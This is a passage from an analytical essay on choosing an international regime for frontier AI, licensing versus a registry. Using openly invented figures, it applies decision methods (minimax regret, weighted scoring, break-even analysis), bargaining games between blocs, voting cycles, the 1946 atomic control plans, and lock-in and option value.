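Minimax regret avoids probabilities, but it depends heavily on which scenarios the analysts include. If they added a worse case in which licensing keeps only 10% coverage, licensing would have an effect of 5% in that case, its regret would rise to 14 points, and the rule would select the registry instead. The same switch happens whenever the worst scenario leaves licensing with less than 16% coverage, however unlikely that scenario is. Anderson and Zachary warn that planners who use minimax rules often replace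 arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

The rule's choice also depends on which options are available. Suppose a delegation proposes a chip agreement that would reduce risk by 10% if developers stay and by 30% if they relocate, because new sites would need imported chips. Licensing's regret after relocation is now 15 points, since the chip agreement would have achieved 30%. The registry's largest regret is still 11 points, and the chip agreement's is 20. The group would switch from licensing to the registry because of a proposal it rejects. A delegation that preferred the registry could make such a proposal to get this result. Anderson and Zachary warn of similar manipulation when firms compete for public projects.

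Herman Chernoff criticized minimax regret in 1954 because an undesirable option can affect the choice among the others. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, replies that this flaw never leads anyone to choose a dominated option. That is true, but it won't satisfy a government whose preferred regime lost because of a proposal nobody supported. Minimax regret is easiest to defend when the parties agree on the scenarios and options before anyone calculates the regrets.

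A planner who can divide a population between two policies can reduce the largest regret further. In the example, Manski's formula would put 11/15 of development under licences and 4/15 under the registry, which would bring the largest regret to just under 3 points. The group cannot reduce its regret this way because it has a single market and the large states have rejected every division.

Break-even analysis calculates how high or low a figure would have to be to justify a decision. Sunstein (2014) suggests that agencies ask how high a regulation's benefits would have to be to justify it. The 73% figure is the answer to a similar question about relocation. Ministers who disagree about whether the probability is 20% or 50% may still agree that it is below 73%, which is enough to make the decision. If their estimates run from 60% to 90%, break-even analysis cannot settle the choice, but it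 does show which estimate they need to improve.

### The chance of adoption

The figures so far apply only if governments adopt whichever regime the group chooses. If a regime has no effect unless it is adopted, its expected effect is its chance of adoption multiplied by the effect it would have in force. The table shows two invented cases.

| Chance of adoption (invented) | Licensing if developers stay | Licensing if they relocate | Registry |
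|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing 0.8, registry 0.5 | 24% | 12% | 9.5% |
| Licensing 0.5, registry 0.9 | 15% | 7.5% | 17.1% |

Licensing does better in the first case and the registry does better in the second, whether or not developers relocate. The probability of relocation, which previously determined the choice, therefore no longer affects it.

Licensing is ahead in both situations if its chance of adoption is more than 1.27 times the registry's (19/15), and behind in both if its chance is less than 0.63 times the registry's (19/30). The probability of relocation affects which regime is ahead only when the ratio is between these limits.

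Adoption can matter more than strictness. Raising licensing's chance of adoption from 0.5 to 0.8 raises its expected effect from 15% to 24%, if developers stay. Stricter licences would have to cut each developer's risk by 80% instead of 50% to achieve the same gain, and they would probably be harder to pass. The group may do better with a milder licence. If it cut each developer's risk by 40% and had a 0.7 chance of adoption, its expected effect would be 0.7 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 16.8%, compared with 15% for the strict version.

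Minimax regret works badly here because it ignores the chances of adoption. Choosing licensing causes the most regret, 19 points, if it fails when the registry would have passed. Choosing the registry causes the most regret, 30 points, if it fails when licensing would have passed and developers would have stayed. Licensing has the smaller maximum regret, so the rule selects it even if its chance of adoption is one in a hundred. If votes or private assurances give the group a reasonable idea of the chances, the group should use expected value instead.

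Counting failure as zero is also an assumption. If the large states would still accept a registry after licensing had failed, the group could try licensing first. In the second case, trying licensing first would give 15% plus half of 17.1%, or about 23.6%, if developers stay, compared with 17.1% for going straight to the registry. Before using the table, the group should find out whether the large states' offer would still stand after a failed attempt at licensing.

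### How a useless option changes the winner

Officials often score each option on several criteria, multiply the scores by weights and add the results. The method is popular because it can combine things that nobody can express in money. The British government doubts the method and, in decisions about public spending, allows it only for assessing a long list of options. An example with two criteria shows how the method can go wrong.

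The group gives risk reduction a weight of 0.55 and ease of joining a weight of 0.45. Licensing scores 30 for risk reduction and 5 out of 10 for ease of joining, while the registry scores 19 and 9. These scores and weights are invented too. To make the two criteria comparable, an analyst rescales each one so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1. Licensing then gets 1 for risk reduction and 0 for ease of joining, and the registry gets the reverse, so licensing wins by 0.55 to 0.45.

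Someone then suggests a joint declaration that is as easy to join as the registry but has no effect on risk. It scores 0 and 9. The analyst rescales the scores again:

| Option (invented figures) | Risk reduction, rescaled | Ease of joining, rescaled | Total with two options | Total with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 1 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Registry | 0.63 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Declaration | 0 | 1 | – | 0.45 |

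The registry now wins by 0.80 to 0.55, although the two regimes and the weights are unchanged. With two options, the weight of 0.55 was spread over the 11 points between 19 and 30, so each point of risk reduction was worth 0.05. Adding the useless declaration widened the range to 30 points, so each point is now worth only 0.018, about a third as much as before. A point of ease is still worth 0.1125.

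*PEJWAK* (Edalatpanah, 2026) proves that this kind of rescaling never changes the order of two options on a single criterion. But it can stretch each criterion by a different amount, which can change the order when the analyst combines the scores. A reviewer who checks the criteria one at a time will therefore find nothing wrong. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) points out that scales set by the options tend to exaggerate small differences, even when no new option is added. If licensing scored 20 and the registry 19, the analyst would rescale them to 1 and 0.

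*On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) traces the systematic study of rank reversal to Belton and Gear, who found it in the analytic hierarchy process, a scoring method based on comparing options in pairs. Saaty and Vargas replied that a reversal can be legitimate, because a new option may change the context of the decision. This could apply if the group learned something from the declaration, for example that the large states will sign a text only if it has no effect. The group should then lower the registry's score for ease and explain why. In the example, the group learns nothing from the declaration, so it has no reason to change the ranking.

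Removing dominated options first would have prevented this reversal, because the registry is as easy to join as the declaration and also reduces risk. But if the declaration were slightly easier to join, scoring 10 for ease, it would not be dominated, and including it would still put the registry ahead, by 0.71 to 0.55.

The remedy is to set the scales before anyone proposes options. The group might measure risk reduction from 0 to 50 points and ease from 0 to 10. With the same weights, licensing then scores 0.555 and the registry 0.614, whether or not the declaration is on the list.

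The group also has to set the weights for those particular scales. If risk reduction had run from 0 to 30 instead, licensing would have won by 0.78 to 0.75 with the same weights. The Government Analysis Function recommends swing weighting, in which people compare the change from the bottom to the top of each scale, and rejects weights based only on how important a criterion sounds. Ministers would say how much more they value a 50% cut in risk than a move from the hardest regime to join to the easiest. If they said three times as much, the weights would be 0.75 and 0.25, and licensing would win by 0.575 to 0.51. The two regimes tie when risk reduction has a weight of about 0.65, so the group can focus on whether that weight should be higher or lower.

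These totals also have no natural zero, so only the differences between them are meaningful. In the three-option table, an official can say that the declaration scores closer to licensing than to the registry, but not that the registry is "45% better" than licensing.

A deeper fault in the example is that it adds the two criteria at all. According to the British guide, a weighted sum is valid only if the trade-off between any two criteria does not depend on how an option does on a third. The guide tells analysts to take notice when people answer "it depends". The value of easy joining depends on how well the regime works, yet the declaration gets 0.45 for being easy to join even though joining it achieves nothing.

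If the ease scores stand for chances of adoption of 0.5 and 0.9, the group should multiply by those chances instead of adding weighted scores. Licensing then achieves 15% if developers stay, the registry 17.1% and the declaration nothing, and no third option can change those results. The group can keep weighted sums for values that are separate, such as risk reduction and a fair say for states without developers. It should also try more than one way of combining the scores, because Martin and Mazzotta, who applied four scoring methods to a hypothetical environmental decision, warn that the results may depend on the method.

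### The charge of false precision

Some critics would reject any numerical comparison of the regimes. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then translate back into vague fears. A forecaster can justify a probability with data on similar events, as car insurers do, or with a reliable model, as astronomers do for asteroids. Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasts of human extinction from AI are only guesses because they have neither.

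Their best evidence is a forecasting tournament held in late 2022, whose participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecaster with a strong track record put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of those forecasters said close to zero.

Track records cannot settle such a dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know every true probability, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which is better. A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replies, in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, that stated probabilities let the public see who predicts AI progress accurately. This is a good defence of forecasts about events that happen often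 enough to check, but not of forecasts about extinction.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to the comparison of licensing with a registry, because that comparison doesn't use the probability of a catastrophe. If licensing removes 30% of the risk and the registry 19%, licensing removes more whether the risk is large or tiny. The probability does matter once the group considers costs. Suppose licensing costs $500 million a year more than the registry, and relocation is 40% likely, which reduces licensing's lead to 5 points. If the chance of a severe accident is 2% a year, licensing lowers it by 0.1 percentage points more than the registry does, and the extra cost is worthwhile if an accident would do more than $500 billion of damage. If the chance is 0.02%, the damage would have to exceed $50 trillion. Without an agreed estimate of the danger, the group can therefore rank the two regimes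 by effect but can't determine whether licensing is worth the extra cost.

The objection has more force against the 50% and 20% reductions per developer, because no country has run either regime long enough to measure them. Manski calls exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions "incredible certitude" and recommends that researchers report ranges instead. Suppose experts will say only that a licence cuts a developer's risk by between 20% and 60%, and an entry in the registry by between 5% and 25%. Allowing for relocation, licensing would then cut overall risk by between 6% and 36%, and the registry by between about 5% and 24%. Neither regime dominates, but minimax regret still favours licensing, because licensing could fall short of the registry by at most about 18 points, while the registry could fall short of licensing by about 31.

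Officials can also ask experts for the ratio between the two reductions, which may be easier to judge than either figure. Licensing is better if its reduction per developer is at least 1.6 times the registry's when developers stay (95/60), or at least 3.2 times when they relocate (95/30). The invented figures give a ratio of 2.5, so licensing is better only if developers stay. An expert who believes that the power to refuse a model reduces risk at least four times as much as a record of it can recommend licensing in either case, without estimating either percentage.

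Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that some harms cannot sensibly be given a number. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they say the state should not limit people's freedom, such as by requiring licences to develop AI models, because of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject. They want governments to prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the main assumptions behind them are wrong. A registry fits this description better than licensing, and in the example it achieves 19% wherever developers go.

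But in the example, joining the registry also means giving up the power to refuse a dangerous model, which could be a serious loss if the danger is great. A reader of their earlier essay made a similar point, that the risk could be higher or lower than expected, so policies should also work if it is high. A minister who accepts the other figures and chooses licensing without mentioning relocation is still assuming that the probability of relocation is below 73%. Stating the number lets other people challenge that assumption.

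### Which inputs research could narrow

Research is most useful where a plausible new finding would change the choice. With the table's assumptions that relocation is 40% likely and both regimes are equally likely to pass, licensing leads by 24% to 19%. The third column shows how much each input would have to change, with the others held fixed, for licensing to lose its lead.

| Input | Invented value | Licensing loses its lead if the value is | What could narrow it |
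|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing's coverage if developers stay | 60% | Below 43% | Counts of models by country and of companies that sell in the group's market |
| Licensing's coverage after relocation | 30% | Below 5% | Companies' sales and their plans for new data centres |
| Probability of relocation | 40% | Above 73% | Evidence of how companies responded to earlier laws; forecasts |
| Registry's coverage | 95% | No value is high enough | Comparison of entries with chip sales and electricity records |
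| Reduction per developer under licensing | 50% | Below 40% | Records of faults that testers found and developers fixed |
| Reduction per developer under the registry | 20% | Above 25% | Records of what governments did after receiving an entry |
| Licensing's chance of adoption, divided by the registry's | 1 | Below 0.79 | Votes, draft laws and private talks with governments |

The first thing to study is how much a registry reduces risk, because an increase from 20% to just over 25% would change the choice. A better estimate of the registry's coverage would not affect the decision, since even with full coverage the registry would reduce risk by only 20%.

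Coverage is the easiest input to measure, because analysts can count models, companies and chips. Relocation and adoption are harder to measure, but forecasters can answer precise questions about them, such as whether a named company will withdraw its newest model from a market within a year. These questions resolve soon enough to show who forecasts well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones for much the same reason.

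The reductions per developer will remain the least certain, because researchers have to infer them from faults and near misses, and a regime that prevents many small accidents may not prevent a large one. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends more funding for research on how attackers actually use AI, better monitoring of failures, and joint studies by researchers who disagree. It also suggests treating the evidence a policy would produce as one of its benefits. Licensing would produce detailed test results for the models it covers, while a registry would produce less detailed records from nearly every developer.

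Researchers can show that licensing prevents more accidents and that a registry gives more states a say, but they cannot supply the weights. Governments have to decide how much of one benefit they would give up for the other.

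## When governments rank the regimes differently

Governments that agree on every figure can still rank two regimes differently, because they give the criteria different weights. One government may care most about stopping dangerous models, and another about keeping foreign officials away from its developers. If both would rather have either regime than none, they both have an interest in reaching an agreement, even though they prefer different regimes.

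### Two blocs and two regimes

Suppose two blocs of states have to choose between licensing and a registry, and neither regime works unless both blocs adopt it. Bloc A prefers licensing and Bloc B prefers a registry. Each cell of the table lists A's benefit first and B's second.

| Invented benefits (A, B) | B adopts licensing | B adopts a registry |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts licensing | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
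| A adopts a registry | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Game theorists call this the Battle of the Sexes. In the story behind the name, a husband wants to see a boxing match and his wife wants to see an opera (GameTheory.net, *Battle of the Sexes*). Both would rather be together than apart, and they have to choose without speaking to each other.

An equilibrium is a combination of choices that neither side can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Here, both blocs adopting licensing is an equilibrium, and so is both adopting a registry. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each bloc leaves its choice partly to chance. If A adopts licensing with probability p, B can expect 2p from licensing and 3(1 − p) from a registry. B is willing to leave its own choice to chance only if these are equal:

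2p = 3(1 − p), so p = 3/5.

By the same reasoning, B adopts the registry with probability 3/5. The blocs then both choose licensing with probability 3/5 × 2/5 = 6/25, and both choose the registry with the same probability. They match 48% of the time and fail to match 52% of the time. Each expects

3 × 6/25 + 2 × 6/25 = 1.2.

If either bloc gave way, it would get 2. The probabilities are a fair description of two blocs that can't tell whether the other is about to concede, even though governments don't choose treaties at random. If the blocs tried again every year with the same odds, they would have a 14% chance of still having no regime after three years.

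Real governments can talk, so they could agree to a coin toss, which would give each bloc 2.5 on average. But each may hope for 3. Bloc A could pass its licensing law before the talks begin, leaving B to choose between 2 and nothing. If B does the same with a registry law, both get nothing until one repeals its law.

The game describes a real dispute only if each side prefers the other's regime to no agreement. In the earlier comparison, the group of states could reduce severe risk by 24% on average by running its licences alone, compared with 19% under the registry. On that criterion, the group should reject the registry. The large states would have to offer the group something else worth at least five percentage points of risk reduction for the two sides to have anything to coordinate.

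### Cheating after an agreement

Now suppose both blocs have adopted licensing. Either could secretly let its developers skip the tests to get ahead of the other bloc's developers. The yearly benefits in the table are invented figures.

| Invented benefits (A, B) | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 3, 2 | −1, 4 |
| A cheats | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

A gains 1 by cheating, whatever B does. B gains by cheating too, so both cheat and end up with nothing, although both would have done better by complying. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and choosing a better regime at the start doesn't remove it.

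Stein (1982) argues in *Coordination and Collaboration* that the two problems produce different kinds of institution. Where states mainly want to avoid a mismatch, they need only coordinate, and the arrangement enforces itself. Stein counts an arrangement as self-enforcing only if a state that breaks it suffers at once from its own action, without anyone retaliating. A pilot who ignores air traffic rules, for example, is in danger immediately. But a coffee-exporting country that sells more than its quota makes money until the other exporters notice, so a quota agreement needs someone to watch for cheating.

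A shared format for registry entries passes Stein's test, because no one else could read the entries of a government that used its own format. A duty to enter every large training run fails it, because a developer may gain by hiding one. Most regimes for frontier AI contain some rules of each kind, and they need inspectors only for the rules that members may gain by breaking. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, warned that scholars were wrong to treat the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of collective action.

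### Patience and power

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) argues that states have to bargain over which version of a treaty to adopt, since there are nearly always several, before they have to enforce it. Fearon models the bargaining as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out for its preferred deal until one gives up. Both go without the benefits of any deal while they wait.

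Suppose the two blocs still get nothing from a mismatch, and both discount the future at a rate r. At r = 10%, a benefit a year away is worth about 10% less than the same benefit today. While a bloc holds out, it loses the 2 a year it would get by conceding. If the other bloc concedes, it gains an extra 1 a year for good, which is worth 1/r today. The gain and the loss balance when the other bloc's chance of conceding is 2r a year. If both blocs concede at this rate, the average wait until one does is 1/(4r) years, which is 2.5 years at a discount rate of 10%, 5 years at 5%, and 12.5 years at 2%.

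The more the blocs care about the future, the longer they wait to concede, because the better deal is worth more to them and a year's delay matters less by comparison. On average, the losses from waiting cancel out the gain from the better deal, so each bloc ends up as well off as if it had conceded on the first day.

Patience, by contrast, makes an agreement easier to enforce. If B cheats on the licensing agreement, it gets 4 a year instead of 2 until A finds out and the agreement collapses. At a discount rate of 10%, B does better to comply as long as A would find out within about seven years. At 30%, which might describe a government that expects to lose office soon, A would have to find out within a little over two years. Bloc A has more to lose, and would comply even if detection took twice as long. A lopsided deal is harder to enforce because the side that gets less from it has less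 reason to comply.

Fearon's conclusion is a problem for anyone designing a permanent treaty, because the longer governments expect it to last, the harder they will bargain over its terms. He cites the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, when governments made the key concessions only as the American negotiators' authority from Congress was about to expire. In the Uruguay Round of the 1980s and 1990s, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to back down on farm subsidies.

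These cases fit the theory but don't prove it. Fearon says that complexity, scientific disagreement and the search for support at home also delay treaties, and that his evidence is only a preliminary check. The model also allows just two deals. When the parties can propose any compromise and know each other's limits, bargaining models usually predict immediate agreement. Delay can still occur when they don't know each other's limits, because a state can hold out to show that it is in a strong position.

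A government is in a strong position here if it would lose little by going without a deal. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, believed in 1955 that the United States was in this position. He wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military production indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Fearon reads this as a decision to keep paying for an arms race in the hope that the Soviet Union would give up first. Matthew Evangelista, whose research Fearon draws on, thinks most American officials preferred the arms race to any agreement they could get. If Evangelista is right, better bargaining would not have produced an agreement.

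Fearon also warns against drawing conclusions from what negotiators argue about. Governments that expect cheating to ruin any deal don't bargain seriously, and may sign something vague. Serious talks therefore tend to happen where enforcement already looks manageable, which makes verification seem less of an obstacle than it is. The non-binding AI declarations of 2026 fit this theory, since nobody can measure a rival's training runs, but governments that didn't want limits at all would have signed similar texts.

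In *Global Communications and National Power: Life on the Pareto Frontier*, Stephen Krasner (1991) puts more weight on power. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which nobody can gain unless someone else loses, and both agreements in the blocs' game are on it. Clever design can help states when they could all gain, but it can't settle which point on the frontier they choose. Krasner finds that relative power usually settled that choice in global communications.

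In his cases, no regime developed where power was very unequal and states disagreed on basic principles, as in radio broadcasting and remote sensing by satellite, and the stronger states did as they liked. States did build regimes when power was more equal and they had to coordinate. Sharing out the radio spectrum caused little conflict before the 1970s, because the main aim was to avoid interference. New technologies later changed who had power and what they wanted, and states began to fight over their shares of the spectrum.

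### Three blocs and a vote

A vote seems an obvious way to settle such a dispute, but with three blocs and three options it may not produce a winner. Suppose country certification joins the list, and the blocs rank the options like this:

| Bloc (invented rankings) | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Licensing | Registry | Certification |
| B | Registry | Certification | Licensing |
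| C | Certification | Licensing | Registry |

Licensing beats the registry by two votes to one, because A and C prefer it. The registry beats certification with the votes of A and B, and certification beats licensing with the votes of B and C. Whichever regime the blocs choose, a majority prefers another. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

Whoever sets the order of voting can exploit this. Suppose A chairs the meeting and asks the blocs to choose first between the registry and certification, then between the winner and licensing. The registry wins the first vote and loses the second to licensing, so A gets its favourite. A different chair could get either of the other options by changing the order.

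The trick can backfire if the other blocs expect it. Bloc B knows that if the registry wins the first round, licensing, its worst option, will win the second. So B can vote for certification in the first round. Certification then wins that round and beats licensing in the next, which leaves A with its own worst option. If the other blocs think ahead like this, A should put licensing against certification first and keep the registry for last. Bloc C will then support licensing, because certification would lose to the registry in the second round. A chair therefore has to know how the other blocs will vote as well as what they want.

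Cycles are less common than this example may suggest. If three voters each ranked three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, about 6%, would produce a cycle. Cycles are rarer when everyone judges the options by the same quality. Suppose the blocs care only about how much power each regime has to stop a model, with licensing at one end, the registry at the other and certification between them. A bloc that likes licensing best would then put certification second. If A did so, certification would beat both other regimes and the order of voting would no longer matter.

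Delegates can check for a cycle by asking each government for its full ranking before anyone proposes a voting order. Governments may lie about their rankings, but the false rankings will at least be on record if they later vote differently.

A majority can also vote for a treaty and still not get the regime it sets out. A state that loses the vote can usually refuse to sign, and if the regime needs that state, the winners have gained nothing. This happened to the first plans for controlling atomic weapons.

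### The Baruch and Gromyko plans

In June 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union presented rival plans to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission within a week of each other. Both said they wanted a world without atomic bombs, but they disagreed about which step should come first.

Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, wanted an international authority to take control of dangerous nuclear work and inspect countries for secret activity. Once that system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. No country could use its veto in the Security Council to escape punishment for a violation. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a treaty banning the production, storage and use of atomic weapons. States would destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, and a committee would work on methods of control. The Soviet Union insisted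 on keeping the veto.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| What comes first | International control and inspection | A ban, and the destruction of existing bombs |
| What comes later | The United States gives up its bombs | States settle how to enforce the ban |
| Veto over punishment | No | Yes |
| Who takes the early risk | The Soviet Union, which opens its territory while the United States is still armed | The United States, which disarms before inspectors can check anyone else |

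At the end of December, the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote made little difference, because the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council and no system of control could work without Soviet participation. The Americans would not disarm based only on a promise. Neither plan took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

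The dispute over the order of steps was one of several causes. In the research that Hatz reviews, Zaidi and Dafoe also blame growing Cold War tension, fears for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Moscow may have preferred building a bomb to any plan that would have prevented it, in which case no order of steps would have helped. The Soviet fear of inspection was real, and it continued after Stalin. When the American envoy Averell Harriman later told Nikita Khrushchev that inspectors would not spy, Khrushchev replied that a mouse in a room with cheese will always go for the cheese, according to Fearon.

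Governments negotiating limits on AI could easily repeat this argument. One side will want inspectors in the data centres before it stops any training, and the other will want training to stop before it lets anyone in. They could proceed in stages, for example with one side opening a tenth of its declared sites in return for a pause in training at a tenth of the other's. A side that cheated would then gain only the benefit of one stage. Staging works poorly for things that can't be divided. An inspector who learns a training method at the first site can't unlearn it, and a developer can't recover the months it lost to a pause.

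### Ways to reach agreement

The simplest solution is for the side that gets its preferred regime to pay the other. If the blocs adopt licensing and A gives B something worth 0.5 a year, both end up with 2.5. A would pay up to 1, because beyond that it would do better under B's registry. Payment also helps when one regime is better overall. If licensing were worth 5 to A and still 2 to B, A could pay B 1.5 a year, and both would be better off than under the registry.

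Payments give B a reason to exaggerate its dislike of licensing, because only B knows how strong that dislike is. A can limit the exaggeration by offering something that is valuable only to a state with the problem B describes. If B says it can't afford testers, for example, A can offer to train some, which is no use to a government that only wanted money.

Offering access to a market or to advanced models can be cheaper than offering cash, because the access may be worth more to the receiver than it costs the giver. Suppose A offers B access worth 1.5 a year on condition that B adopts licensing. Licensing is now worth 3.5 to B and the registry only 3, so B switches. If the access costs A less than 1, A also does better than under the registry. But B has to believe the offer, and after the American order of June 2026, other governments may value a promise of access less and ask for copies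 of the weights instead.

States can also threaten to withhold access, as in the plan to restrict trade with uncertified states. A group of states can threaten to go ahead without the one that is holding out. When talks with Britain over the Single European Act stalled in the 1980s, France and Germany raised the prospect of forming their own free trade area. Fearon's account suggests that the risk of exclusion makes states less willing to hold out, unless the agreement can't work without them. A registry that left out the United States and China would miss most frontier models, so neither has much reason to fear being excluded.

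Taking turns favours whichever bloc goes first. If the blocs alternated between five years of licensing and five years of a registry, starting with licensing, a discount rate of 10% would make the arrangement worth an average of 2.62 a year to A and 2.38 to B. They could toss a coin for the first turn. A greater problem is that A may refuse to close the licensing authority after five years, because by then it will have staff, laws and supporters. Taking turns is easier with smaller things, such as who chairs the governing board or who hosts the testing centre.

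The blocs could also start from something neither proposed. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that people who need to coordinate often settle on a choice because it stands out and each expects the other to notice it. He called such a choice a focal point. Fearon thinks international regimes create focal points, because each round of talks leaves precedents for the next. Licensing and a registry both start with the same filing by the developer, so a common form for that filing favours neither bloc.

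The form's definitions are less neutral than they look. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) points out that the new channel between Washington and Beijing has no agreed definition of an AI incident. It urges India to help define "incident" and "capability threshold" before the two powers settle both terms themselves. A country with few developers may have more influence over a definition now than over a treaty later, because other governments will be reluctant to reopen terms they already use.

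A neutral start can, however, delay the full agreement. Suppose the common form gives each bloc a benefit of 1 a year while they argue about the rest. Conceding now gains a bloc only 1 a year instead of 2, so it has less reason to hurry. In the war of attrition, the average wait at a discount rate of 10% doubles from two and a half years to five. By their own reckoning the blocs lose nothing, because the benefit from the form makes up for the longer wait. Countries outside the talks lose more if they depend on the full regime for their safety. The blocs could reduce this problem by agreeing that the form will lapse on a fixed date unless they have chosen a regime by then, but they would have to be willing to let it lapse.

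### If power settles the matter

Some scholars would say that governments do not choose international regimes from a set of options, as all this assumes. Krasner's history of communications supports them, and so does the work of the political scientist Jack Knight. As Farrell (2024) recalls in *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light*, Knight uses the same kind of game as the two blocs' to argue that power shapes a society's rules more than most economists think. The side that is better able to wait gets the rule it wants. Some states may not even need to bargain, because a state that already gets its favourite outcome by acting alone has no reason to join a regime, however unhappy the others are, as Stein (1990) observes in *Why Nations Cooperate*. The United States may see its lead in AI as putting it in this position.

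Habit is another reason to doubt that a list of new regimes reflects the choice governments face. Joseph Jupille, Walter Mattli and Duncan Snidal, in *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce* (2013), argue that governments have limited time and information, so they look for an arrangement that is good enough. They tend to use the institution they already have. If that doesn't work, they select another existing one, then try to change one, and create a new one only when the easier options have failed. On this view, the six new regimes are mostly last resorts, and a government should begin by asking what its existing institutions could do.

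The objection is largely right about who gets the better deal, but it doesn't explain whether states will reach one. In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs and had nearly every vote in the commission. It still couldn't get its plan adopted, because it needed the agreement of the Soviet Union, which it could neither persuade nor force. Krasner himself accepts that where states had coordination problems, all of them would have been worse off without regimes. A powerful state that wants a rival to disclose its training runs needs the rival's agreement as much as a weaker state would.

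Governments can't settle the technical questions through power either. If a strong government skips the tests of feasibility and compatibility, it may prevail over the others but end up with a regime that doesn't work.

The comparison mainly helps weaker governments decide what to ask for in return for accepting a regime they like less. If the large states insist on a registry, the group that prefers licensing can work out that it is giving up five points of risk reduction and ask for something of similar value, such as test results before each release. It can also work out how long it is worth waiting. Without those figures, it may accept too little or hold out for a regime that is worth hardly more to it than the one on offer.

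The balance of power may also change before a treaty is ready, as it did in Krasner's cases. If today's leaders then accepted a proposal they had blocked, the governments that had already worked out its terms could move first.

The method is least useful to a small country with no developers, a small market and only one regime open to it. Such a country can't change the terms, and it gains little from scoring options that nobody will offer it. Its only decision is whether to join, and for that it needs to know what burdens the regime would impose, what protection it would bring, and whether its larger neighbours will join.

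## When to choose, and how to keep a way out

A government that adopts a regime early knows little about the risks the regime will have to control. If it waits to learn more, the developers and states it wants to restrain may grow too powerful to accept restraint. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this the Collingridge dilemma and think it is especially severe for AI because the technology changes so quickly. They also expect verified limits on development to be easiest to agree on before one country pulls far ahead, since a leader has little reason to give up a large lead.

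The dilemma is less severe if governments can change course later. How easily they can do so depends largely on what they write into the first agreement.

### Why early choices are hard to reverse

Lock-in occurs when an early choice has become too costly to reverse. Money already spent shouldn't count toward that cost. If a group of states has spent $200 million on a licensing authority, the money is gone whichever regime the group runs next year. Ministers may count it anyway, because closing the authority would look like admitting a mistake. The authority's trained testers and working laboratories are a better reason to keep it, since a new regime might have to pay to replace them.

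People also come to depend on a regime. Staff want to keep their jobs, and companies that already hold licences may defend a rule that slows newcomers. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) draws on political science to warn that AI arrangements may bring increasing returns to those who build around them. It recommends evaluating these arrangements before they become hard to leave.

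Treaty rules can block changes that most members want. Cihon and colleagues cite the International Labour Organization, which struggled in the 1990s to reform how it made rules and who took part. They also show that one treaty's design can spread to the next. The Kyoto Protocol largely took its targets and timetables from the Montreal Protocol, which had drawn on a treaty about air pollution. Most countries still frame their Paris Agreement pledges as targets and timetables.

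Inaction can have a similar effect. *Foundations for the Future* (2021) points out that deciding not to create an institution also shapes what governments can do later. For example, while they wait, a developer may publish model weights that no later regime can recall.

*Metis AI* (2026) summarises a 1974 result by the economists Arrow and Fisher. When a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, keeping the ability to change course has a value of its own, which an ordinary comparison of expected results tends to understate.

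A regime can also be too easy to leave. States accept limits partly because the same limits bind their rivals, and this offers little reassurance if a rival can leave at short notice.

### What a way out is worth over ten years

In the running example, the group of states still has to choose between licensing and a registry, but it now looks ten years ahead. All the figures are invented and are based on the assumptions that the risk of a severe accident is the same every year, that developers stay, and that governments are certain to adopt whichever regime the group chooses.

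As in the one-period comparison, licensing removes 30% of each year's risk and the registry removes 19%. If one point is 1% of a year's risk, licensing removes 300 points over ten years, which is equivalent to removing all the risk for three years.

The registry starts lower but may develop into something better. After two years of filing entries, there is a 40% chance that the large states will let inspectors check those entries at their data centres. The regime would then remove 60% of the risk each year. Otherwise it stays at 19%. The registry's expected total is

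2 × 19 + 8 × (0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 19) = 321 points.

The registry ends up 21 points ahead of licensing, even though it is weaker at first. It would lose that lead if the chance of inspections were below about 34%. Licensing is ahead by 90 points to 73 after three years, and the registry catches up only after about six.

The table adds two plans that let the group make part of the decision later.

| Plan (invented figures) | Points in the first three years | Points in ten years |
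|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 90 | 300 |
| Registry, with a permanent promise not to license | 73 | 321 |
| Registry, with a right to bring licences back after two years | 80 | 374 |
| No regime for a year, then a choice with full knowledge | 51 | 345 |

Under the third plan, the group can restore its licences if the large states refuse inspectors. This right is worth about 53 points over ten years, because there is a 60% chance that the group will use it and gain 11 points a year for eight years. The large states have demanded a permanent promise, which would remove this right, so the group would lose roughly that much by agreeing.

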